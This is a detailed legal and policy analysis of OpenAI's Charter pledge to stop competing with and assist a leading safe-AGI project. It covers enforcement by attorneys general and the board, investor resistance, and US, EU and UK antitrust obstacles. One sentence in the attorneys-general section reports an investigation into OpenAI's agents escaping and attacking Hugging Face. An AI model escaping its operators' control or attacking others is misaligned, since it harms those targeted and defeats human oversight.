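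The reports were right that OpenAI's emphasis had changed. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a shift from the long-term risks of AGI toward the social and economic effects of today's AI. In June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that "five core principles" guide its work, the same five as in April: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

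This creates a small legal problem for OpenAI, which told California that the Charter describes the principles the PBC will use. If the PBC now uses five others, Bonta could argue that the statement is no longer true. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a company can have two sets of principles, one for AGI and one for its current business. The Charter page still introduces its contents as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

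Altman also promised in April that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Dropping the pledge without an announcement would break that promise too. But OpenAI could hold almost any view of the pledge while leaving it online and never mentioning it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation.

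The coalition has twice asked OpenAI to explain how it would carry out the pledge. In November 2025 it wanted OpenAI to disclose this immediately. In September 2026 it asked for an answer in OpenAI's first annual mission report, including whether OpenAI was still committed and what it had done to prepare. The report had not yet been published and was due around the end of October. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline or answered the question.

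### What the attorneys general could do

Bonta could start by asking OpenAI whether it has a procedure for judging how close its rivals are to AGI, who runs it and what they last concluded. Under paragraph 18 of the agreement with the California Department of Justice, senior people from the PBC must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Asking at one of these meetings would take almost no effort, and OpenAI would find it uncomfortable to have no answer.

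A lawsuit would be much harder. Suppose an outside evaluator announced that Anthropic had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI carried on as before. California would have to persuade a judge that paragraph 4 obliges OpenAI to follow the Charter, that Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and that Anthropic came close to AGI before OpenAI did. If the state proved all of that, the judge would still have to decide what "assisting" means, and courts are usually reluctant to enforce a promise to work out the details later. They are also reluctant to supervise a company's daily work, which an order to help a competitor would require.

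The attorneys general would have a better case against the nonprofit's directors, who owe duties to the mission and the public. The directors would be hard to challenge if they had looked carefully at Anthropic and decided it did not qualify. Their position would be weaker if they had never considered the question, and a judge could then order them to decide it without dictating the result.

Both offices reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments, according to Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Bonta's office is already investigating the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. But Bonta and Jennings are elected politicians with limited staff, and a lawsuit over harm that has already happened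 is easier to explain to voters than one over a pledge from 2018. Either could also lose office before the pledge becomes relevant.

### Rivals, the public and Elon Musk

Anthropic probably could not sue OpenAI for refusing to help it. Anthropic gave OpenAI nothing in return for the pledge, so it would struggle to show that they had a contract. The California agreement would not help Anthropic either, because under paragraph 23 its terms apply only to the parties. Members of the public probably could not sue either, since the attorneys general are supposed to act for them. If OpenAI signed one of the case-by-case agreements that the Charter mentions, the leading project could sue to enforce it, provided that antitrust law allowed the agreement.

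Musk sued OpenAI as a founder and donor, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. According to Obsolete, the judge made clear that she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Her position helps the attorneys general most, because they do have standing. But it does little to show whether anyone can enforce the pledge, since a court can decide whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose without interpreting the Charter's promise to a rival.

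*Musk v. Altman* produced useful testimony about how the nonprofit supervises the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two model releases and met no resistance. The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information. The committee can evidently slow the company down, but asking it to postpone a release is a far smaller request than asking it to stop competing.

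### A board that would have to overrule itself

On paper, the nonprofit's board could enforce the pledge more easily than any court could. If the PBC's directors refused to honor it, the board could replace them with people who would.

In practice, the nonprofit's board would mostly be replacing its own members. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second independent member. As directors of the nonprofit, the other nine would have to decide that they had been wrong as directors of the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nobody had ever seen it impose its values on the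 business. Kolter's testimony about delayed releases is weak evidence against that.

The nonprofit also seems poorly equipped to notice that a rival has met the trigger. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

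Standing down would be expensive for the charity too. The coalition estimated the charity's stake at $190 billion to $221.5 billion, and the charity will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The directors could tell themselves that this money will do more for humanity than helping Anthropic would. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three ultimately settle such conflicts in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal structure.

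### How investors and Microsoft could resist

Shareholders who opposed standing down could sue or try to remove directors. A lawsuit over lost profits would probably fail if standing down counted as a safety decision, because the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires directors to ignore those profits in such decisions. If it didn't count as one, the directors would have to show that they had balanced everyone's interests. Delaware law gives them a lot of room to do this if they are well informed and have no personal stake in the outcome. Some directors might have such a stake, since Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors the nonprofit had at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

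Removing directors takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, as Not For Private Gain explained in 2025. Microsoft, the other outside shareholders and employees together held about 74% when the restructuring took effect. That is enough to win such a vote without the nonprofit, but only if Microsoft and most of the others vote together. They could remove no more than a third of the PBC's directors in any twelve months (three of the present nine), and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Investors can therefore remove directors for honoring the pledge, but removing the whole board would take years.

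Microsoft has other ways to make standing down difficult. According to Obsolete, it had the power to block the 2025 restructuring and agreed to it only in exchange for new terms and a stake worth $135 billion. Under those terms, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI stopped training new models, it would still owe money for computing power it no longer needed, unless Microsoft let it pass the capacity on to the leading project, which might be a good form of assistance.

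Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until AGI was verified, if that came sooner. Those dates may have changed in April 2026, when the AGI clause appears to have ended. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now cover AGI too, so OpenAI could not offer the leading project exclusive use of everything it had built, and a cautious project might not want code that Microsoft could also use. In 2019, Amodei described Microsoft as having the power to block a merger, but it is unclear whether Microsoft still has it.

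### What a stock market listing would change

AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how OpenAI's directors have balanced the mission against profit. In a private PBC, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, which is about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In a listed PBC, Delaware law sets the threshold at 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A few wealthy supporters of the pledge could easily buy that much and sue. But the directors would still have wide discretion, and the Charter would still be missing from the certificate of incorporation.

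Most new shareholders would have bought for growth, however, and many would sell or sue if OpenAI announced that it was leaving the race. To protect itself, OpenAI would probably have to warn investors about the pledge in its prospectus, which describes a company's risks before it lists its shares. That warning could be the clearest statement in years of whether OpenAI still considers itself bound. If OpenAI left the pledge out, investors could fairly assume that the company did not expect to act on it.

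The nonprofit's control could also weaken. Its power to appoint directors and approve a merger comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts only as long as it holds them. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the safety committee's separate contractual rights, would remain in force after a stock market listing. New investors might press the nonprofit to give up its Class N shares. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit's board decides whether to do so.

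## Does competition law let rivals stop competing or merge?

US antitrust law allows OpenAI to leave the race to AGI on its own whenever it likes. Agreeing with the leading project to leave would be legally risky, because courts treat a deal between rivals not to compete as one of the worst antitrust offenses. Judges would look more closely at the merits of a merger, but the government would start by presuming that a merger between two leading developers was illegal.

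| What OpenAI does | Main US statute | How a court would probably judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Ends its AGI work on its own | None | Lawful |
| Agrees with the leading project to end it | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Possibly per se illegal |
| Does safety research with the leading project | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Rule of reason, often favorable |
| Merges with the leading project or sells it the AGI business | Clayton Act, Section 7 | Illegal if it may substantially lessen competition |

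Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most of them under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market, are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them whatever the companies' reasons. Under either test, people harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges over the clearest violations.

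### Quitting alone and quitting by agreement

A company can close a product or a line of research for any reason, including concern about safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied this rule to OpenAI's pledge. He thought that if OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, its exit might count as a purely unilateral decision, in which case Section 1 would not apply, even though customers would have one fewer developer to choose from.

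But OpenAI also promised to assist the leading project, and to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". The Charter by itself is only an offer, which the leading project would presumably have to accept. The legal risk begins at that point, because the two companies would then have a contract under which one of them stops competing with the other. Felstead thinks a court might see this as an illegal agreement to restrict output, though he adds that a real case would depend on more specific facts.

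In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court considered an agreement much like a stop-and-assist pledge, in which one company stopped competing with its rival and started assisting it. Both companies had been selling preparation courses for Georgia's bar exam. One left the state and licensed its course materials to the other for a share of the revenue, and each promised to stay out of the other's territory. The price of the course soon rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

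OpenAI could point out that it would be leaving for safety reasons, and that the leading project would not have to promise anything about OpenAI's other markets. The second point is stronger, because good motives don't make a per se illegal agreement legal. A payment to OpenAI would weaken its position. Giving the runner-up a share of the leader's profits can in theory make a race less intense, but it would look a lot like the bar-exam deal.

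Courts are more lenient when a promise not to compete supports a larger, legitimate deal. Someone who sells a bakery, for example, can usually promise not to open another one across the street. Felstead quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's 1985 opinion that the rule of reason normally applies when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". OpenAI would therefore face less legal risk if it pooled its researchers and computers with the leading project's than if it only agreed to stop competing. A judge would still ask whether the joint work required OpenAI to abandon its own.

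OpenAI could also separate stopping from assisting. It would decide by itself to end its AGI work, announce the decision, and only later offer help that did not depend on its having stopped. It could publish its safety research, which requires no agreement, or license its models to every developer on the same terms.

A court can infer an agreement from the circumstances, though, and private talks with the leader just before the announcement would make one look more likely. Judges are also suspicious when a company acts against its own interests and the move makes sense only if a rival has promised something in return. Giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars might well look like that. The Charter could help OpenAI, since a public promise from 2018 is decent evidence that the company had its own reasons.

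### From a pause to standing down

The Anthropic Institute wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent such a coordinated pause, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cited *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, in which the Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

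He also found that a pause works best if the developers make firm commitments, notify each other, check that everyone has stopped and punish cheating. But each of these is also evidence of an agreement.

The same tradeoff applies if OpenAI stops competing. The leader would want inspection rights and a clear promise, preferably in writing, to be sure that OpenAI had stopped. But a written promise would also be useful evidence for a plaintiff in an antitrust suit.

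An independent evaluator could reduce the problem without removing it. Felstead considered a version of the pause in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop if any of their models fails a test. He thought this was easier to defend than a direct agreement, but the developers' commitments would still work together like a coordinated restraint. OpenAI would have no such arrangement with its competitors if it alone decided to stand down whenever a public evaluator judged a rival to be close to AGI.

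The two cases differ most on that option. A pause by one developer accomplishes little, as Felstead and Anthropic both say, since the others carry on. Standing down requires only one developer to stop, so OpenAI can lawfully do at least the stopping by itself. Its exit might not reduce output much. If the leading project used OpenAI's chips to serve more customers, the argument that the two had restricted output would be weaker, though the market would still have lost a competitor.

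In other respects a pause is easier to defend than standing down. When a pause ends, the same developers are still there, whereas standing down might remove one for good. An agreement to stand down also resembles *market allocation*, in which competitors divide up customers, territories or products. Felstead gives the example of two labs agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. If OpenAI agreed to keep its chatbot and leave AGI to the leading project, the two would be dividing the field in much the same way. Courts treat market allocation as a classic per se offense.

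### Would a judge listen to a safety defense?

If a court applied the per se rule, OpenAI could not argue that standing down was safer. If it applied the rule of reason, OpenAI could make the argument but might still lose because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing prices before a client had chosen an engineer. Their society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts.

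Congress had already chosen competition, so the Court did not have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Companies could not exempt themselves by arguing that competition was bad for their industry. OpenAI's stated reason for the pledge, that a race late in AI development would leave too little time for safety, is very close to the engineers' argument, which the Court rejected.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* similarly warns that public safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and they were divided. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but cautioned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another said that *Professional Engineers*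 arguably stops courts and agencies from trading competition for safety at all.

OpenAI's best reply would be that safety is part of what customers are buying. If two developers could together build a reliable AGI system that neither could build alone, their cooperation would give customers a better product, which is a benefit to competition and not an excuse for restricting it. The NCAA case offers some support. The Court declined to apply the per se rule there because sports leagues need some agreements to have anything to sell, but it still struck down the television plan. The Court also said it was not relying on the NCAA's nonprofit status, so having a charity in charge would probably not help OpenAI much.

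This reply works much better for assisting than for stopping. Customers may get a safer product from joint testing, but it is hard to see how they would benefit from an agreement that bars other developers from offering one. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would fall largely on people who were not party to any transaction, but no developer's lawyer could count on that. He expects the prospect of years in court to deter companies even from agreements they might successfully defend. Four consumers have already sued over an alleged slowdown.

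### What the Cooperative Research Act protects

Companies have more freedom to do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), they limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. They may recover their legal fees if they win.

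The Act covers experiments, testing, exchanges of research information and joint production, but its exclusions are a problem for the pledge. It does not cover agreements that allocate a market or restrict what the partners sell. It also excludes most restrictions on a partner's other research, unless the venture reasonably needs them to protect its confidential information.

| What OpenAI and the leading project agree | Does the Act protect it? |
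|---|---|
| To test each other's models for dangerous behavior | Yes |
| To pool staff and chips for safety experiments | Yes |
| To build an AGI system together | Probably, as joint production |
| To tell each other their prices and marketing plans | Only if the venture reasonably needs this |
| That OpenAI will end its own AGI research | No, unless this is needed to protect the venture's secrets |
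| That OpenAI will leave a market to the leading project | No |

OpenAI would therefore have protection for much of "start assisting" but very little for "stop competing". An agreement outside the Act isn't automatically illegal, but ordinary Section 1 law applies to it, and the partners could face triple damages.

Just Security objects that the notification process suits AI badly because researchers often need to cooperate quickly and without a formal contract. That criticism is fair when engineers have just found a flaw in several companies' models, but it matters less for the pledge, since OpenAI always expected to negotiate written agreements. The companies could also ask the Justice Department how it would react to a proposed deal. An answer often takes months, which would be acceptable if AGI were two years away, but the answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

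The FTC and the Justice Department also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors until they withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead notes that the guidelines included a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. With five comparable developers, two could have worked together and just qualified. In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain.

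### The arithmetic of a merger

A full merger would remove OpenAI from the market more completely than any contract, but no court would treat it as illegal per se. Under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a judge would ask whether the merger might substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

The agencies start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of how concentrated a market is. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results. For five hypothetical developers with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the index would be 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

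If companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² is 2ab more than a² + b². A merger of the top two adds 2 × 30 × 25 = 1,500, for a total of 3,750.

Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. A merger of the top two meets both tests by a wide margin, but so do some much smaller deals.

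| Shares of the merging developers | Rise in the index | New index | Merged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 1,500 | 3,750 | 55% |
| 30% and 10% | 600 | 2,850 | 40% |
| 20% and 15% | 600 | 2,850 | 35% |
| 15% and 10% | 300 | 2,550 | 25% |

Even a merger between the two smallest developers would trigger the presumption. The leader would trigger it by buying any competitor with more than about 1.7% of the market, since 2 × 30 × 1.7 is just over 100.

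The 2010 thresholds were higher, at an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), but every merger in the table would have exceeded those too. After the administration changed in 2025, the FTC announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and its chairman addressed any doubt about the standards in a memo to staff, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025). No replacement appears to have followed.

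The guidelines do not bind judges, but the presumption comes from the Supreme Court, which decided in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) that a 30% share threatened undue concentration. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts had cited the new guidelines almost entirely for principles already in earlier versions, most prominently this presumption. Companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further their merger exceeds the thresholds.

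OpenAI could make the market more concentrated without breaking any of these rules. Suppose it is the developer with 25% and it closes, and its customers move to the other four in proportion to their size. Those four would then have shares of 40, 26.7, 20 and 13.3%. The index would rise to about 2,889, but the agencies would have no merger to challenge.

A merger would also require OpenAI to keep competing for a while. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the agencies and wait, usually for at least 30 days and much longer if the agencies investigate. During the wait, OpenAI could not stop training models as part of the deal. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for combining too early, after a buyer had halted new drilling at the company it was acquiring. OpenAI could still pause for its own reasons, but after signing a merger agreement it would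 struggle to prove that the pause was unrelated to the deal.

Federal approval would not stop states from suing. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* reports that state attorneys general independently took on Nexstar's purchase of Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery.

### Which market would count?

The result depends on which market the shares are measured in. OpenAI sells chatbots to consumers, coding tools to programmers and access to its models to other businesses, and a merger might matter greatly in one of these markets and hardly at all in another.

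Suppose a court accepted a market twice as large, in which ten smaller companies with 5% each sold acceptable substitutes. The five developers' shares would halve, and the index would be 812.5. A merger of the top two would raise the index to 1,187.5 and give the merged company a 27.5% share, so neither presumption would apply.

OpenAI's lawyers would certainly argue for the bigger market, but the agencies need to find harm in only one valid market, and a narrow market can exist inside a broad one. The Justice Department's *Market Definition* sets out one way to find a market's limits, the hypothetical monopolist test. Officials imagine that one company controls a group of products and ask whether it could profitably offer significantly worse terms. They often use a price increase of 5%, but worse terms can also mean lower quality or less "innovative effort".

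This last item could count against extra safety testing of AGI. A developer with no rivals might spend an extra year on testing, which is what OpenAI hoped to make possible. An official could treat the delay as reduced innovation, and so as a sign that competition had been benefiting customers. The developer would answer that a safer system is a better one, but it would have to show that customers thought so too.

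AGI also has no sales yet, so nobody can calculate market shares in the usual way. The agencies can count significant competitors instead. A joint venture limited to AGI might leave five chatbots on the market but reduce the number of serious AGI projects from five to four. The agencies could challenge it for that reduction alone.

### Safety benefits and failing firms

Merging developers could try to rebut the presumption by showing that their merger would make AI safer. The Justice Department's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* makes this difficult. The agencies want a verifiable benefit that the companies could not get without merging and that will soon prevent the loss of competition in the affected market. They do not count benefits outside that market if the merger still harms competition within it.

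To count in a merger's favour under competition law, a benefit generally must be verifiable, require the merger and reach customers. A lower risk of catastrophe meets these tests poorly. Nobody can reliably verify that a merger cuts the risk from, say, 10% to 5%. The companies could share safety research by contract instead, and most of the people they protected would not be customers. Faster safety work that gave customers a more dependable product would be a better argument, but joint research could probably achieve that too.

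The developers might instead argue that the one standing down would have failed anyway. Under the failing-firm defense, a merger can go ahead if a company is about to collapse, has little or no hope of reorganizing in bankruptcy, and has looked in good faith for a less harmful buyer without finding one. Fishkin, Rafkin and Kuykendall (2020), in *Epic Fail*, write that in practice the defense "rarely succeeds". OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, would not come close to qualifying. Falling behind in technology is not a business failure, and any offer above the liquidation value of its assets would count as a reasonable alternative.

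The agencies sometimes consider a failing division instead of a whole company, so OpenAI could point to the cost of its AGI research. But they discount losses from work that helps the rest of the business, and that research also improves the models OpenAI sells.

A more promising argument comes from *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers. One of them had few uncommitted reserves, so its past sales exaggerated how strongly it could compete in future. OpenAI could similarly claim that it had fallen too far behind to matter in the race to AGI, even if it still had a popular chatbot.

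Unfortunately, a merger is easiest to justify under competition law when it is least useful for safety. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader becomes careless only when the runner-up is close, and merging with a close runner-up removes the most competition.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it has a written exception that leaves more room for a safety argument. The ban, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". It can apply to American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic if their agreement affects the European market, wherever they sign it.

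The EU's highest court has ruled on an agreement to pay competitors to leave a market. Irish beef processors had too much capacity, and those that stayed in business planned to compensate those that shut down. In 2008 the court held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even if the industry was in trouble. A court could easily view an agreement that paid OpenAI to abandon AGI the same way.

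Unlike a per se violation in America, such an agreement can still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts competition no more than necessary.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The European Commission used this exception in 1999, when it allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. The agreement would save buyers money on electricity and reduce pollution. Under the Commission's current guidelines on sustainability agreements, benefits to society can also count if the people who gain largely overlap with the customers. An agreement that prevented an AI catastrophe would fit that reasoning quite well, because the customers would be among the people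 it saved.

In principle, a safety benefit can therefore justify an agreement in Europe, but the pledge would have trouble meeting the last two conditions. The washing-machine makers gave up certain models and kept competing, whereas OpenAI would stop competing. Regulators would ask why shared tests or a common safety standard were not enough. If only two or three serious developers remained, an exit by agreement might also eliminate too much competition, whatever its benefits.

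Joint research again gets more lenient treatment. The EU regulation that Felstead quotes says consumers can generally expect to benefit from joint research, and it automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. In the five-developer example, only the two smallest would qualify. They could even agree not to do competing research in the same field, but only until their project ended. The exemption would therefore suit a temporary partnership better than a permanent exit.

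The Commission assesses whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. It may soon be more open to claims about innovation. Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies* describes draft guidelines that put more emphasis on a merger's benefits, but calls the change "a recalibration rather than a revolution". The Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

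The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Its Competition Act 1998 bans anticompetitive agreements, with an exception that has essentially the same four conditions. In 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, decided to count benefits to all British consumers when it judges agreements to fight climate change. Developers could ask the CMA to treat agreements on catastrophic AI risk the same way, but it wrote that policy only for climate agreements.

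In merger cases, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can consider lower prices, higher quality, greater choice and more innovation for customers. Safety could count as quality, but a benefit to humanity in general is not one of these categories. The CMA also takes a broad view of what counts as a merger. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, qualified as one, although it then cleared the deal. OpenAI might therefore need the CMA's approval to move its researchers to the leading project, even if it sold no shares.

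## Could governments lift the antitrust obstacle?

Congress could pass a law allowing almost any arrangement between OpenAI and the leading project, including a merger. Without such a law, federal officials can promise not to sue, but they usually can't stop states or customers from suing. As of early December 2026, the federal government appears not to have given AI developers an antitrust exemption. The closest thing to one is a Senate bill from July, which might protect an agreement under which OpenAI stops developing AGI. However, the bill would allow only security-related help from OpenAI and probably wouldn't cover a merger.

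### The request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warned that some coordination between developers was "legally challenging" and asked for the government support it would need.

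According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote that the government could stay out of the discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would not cover an agreement to slow down, let alone one to stand down. Since no federal agency has a general power to waive antitrust law, the waiver Amodei wanted would have to be either a promise not to prosecute or a new statute.

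Amodei's competitors quickly agreed. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and Musk posted, "Dario is right." Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, but he did not think the companies had to wait for an antitrust exemption before they started.

Officials in Washington were much less receptive. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For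 Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company might want both regulation and permission to cooperate until it arrives. But Ferguson had some reason for suspicion, since the companies would benefit from an exemption immediately and the regulation might never come.

### Four subscribers go to court

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action, *Buist*, in federal court in Northern California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. As Huamani describes the complaint, the plaintiffs think the companies coordinated mostly on September 12, in public, through Amodei's essay and his competitors' replies. They trace the start of the coordination to the July statement in which AI workers asked for a slowdown.

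The plaintiffs have a hard case to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required people who allege a conspiracy to give facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Companies may also lobby together for new laws, as the plaintiffs acknowledge. Praise for an essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. Still, an illegal agreement does not have to be in writing, and a competitor's post saying "I agree" could help the plaintiffs. No court appears to have ruled on the case yet.

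The plaintiffs do not object to a company that slows its own work for safety, so on their theory OpenAI could stand down by itself. But if the leading project publicly accepted the offer in OpenAI's Charter, a plaintiff could point to the two public statements as evidence of an agreement, and they would match much more closely than Amodei's essay and Musk's three words.

Lobbying continued after the lawsuit. Developers had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's October article *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means building defenses against competitors. The exemption would go well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described a month earlier.

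### What the Senate bill would protect

Some members of Congress were working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed one as an addition to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Their announcement, Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), is mostly about Chinese theft of American models. It lists a range of supporters, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety.

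The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could give each other information and "assistance", which includes hardware and staff, to deal with certain security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, as long as they told the Justice Department first. The risks include AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that its developers can no longer control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to either.

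An agreement that OpenAI will stop building AGI fits this wording quite well, since ending development is one way of limiting it. The bill's ban on dividing up markets applies only to the sharing of information and assistance, so it does not expressly rule out an agreement that leaves AGI to the leading project. But Banks's office described the ban as if it covered everything, and a judge might hesitate to treat a permanent exit as a "limit".

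The main difficulty is that the companies would have to prove in court that reducing the security risk was their "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the agreement serving another aim. If OpenAI received a share of the leader's future profits, a plaintiff would obviously object that the agreement also served a commercial aim. A plaintiff might make the same objection even if OpenAI received nothing, because the leader would gain from losing a competitor.

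OpenAI would also have to restrict its help. The company receiving it must use it for a security purpose and have controls to limit other uses. OpenAI could lend chips to test whether the leader's model obeys its operators, but not to train a more capable one. Such limited help matches OpenAI's later summary of the pledge as helping others "advance safety", but falls short of the merger OpenAI said it would accept in a March 2019 draft announcement of its new for-profit company.

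Even if the companies proved their good faith, the attorney general could ask a court to stop them by showing that their agreement would probably increase the covered security risks overall. Those risks include dangerous AI development by China, so an attorney general might argue that the United States could not safely lose one of its best developers. OpenAI could reply that pooling talent would strengthen the remaining American project, but it could only help that project for security purposes.

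The bill does not mention mergers. A merged company would keep selling AI products, so it would struggle to show that it had merged only to reduce security risks.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026), and Hawley sits on that committee. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether the final bill will contain one.

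### Other ways to get permission

The government has several alternatives to this bill, and most of them suit pacing better than standing down.

| Legal route | Pacing | Agreement to stand down | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a review letter | Reduces the federal risk | Reduces the federal risk, if officials are willing | The agencies review mergers separately |
| Amended Cooperative Research Act | Yes, for a limited time | Perhaps, if it is temporary | No |
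| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | Possibly, for up to five years at a time | Unlikely |
| A law that imposes the duty | Yes | Yes, if Congress writes one | Yes, but with a risk of having to pay compensation |
| Approval of one merger | No | No | Yes |

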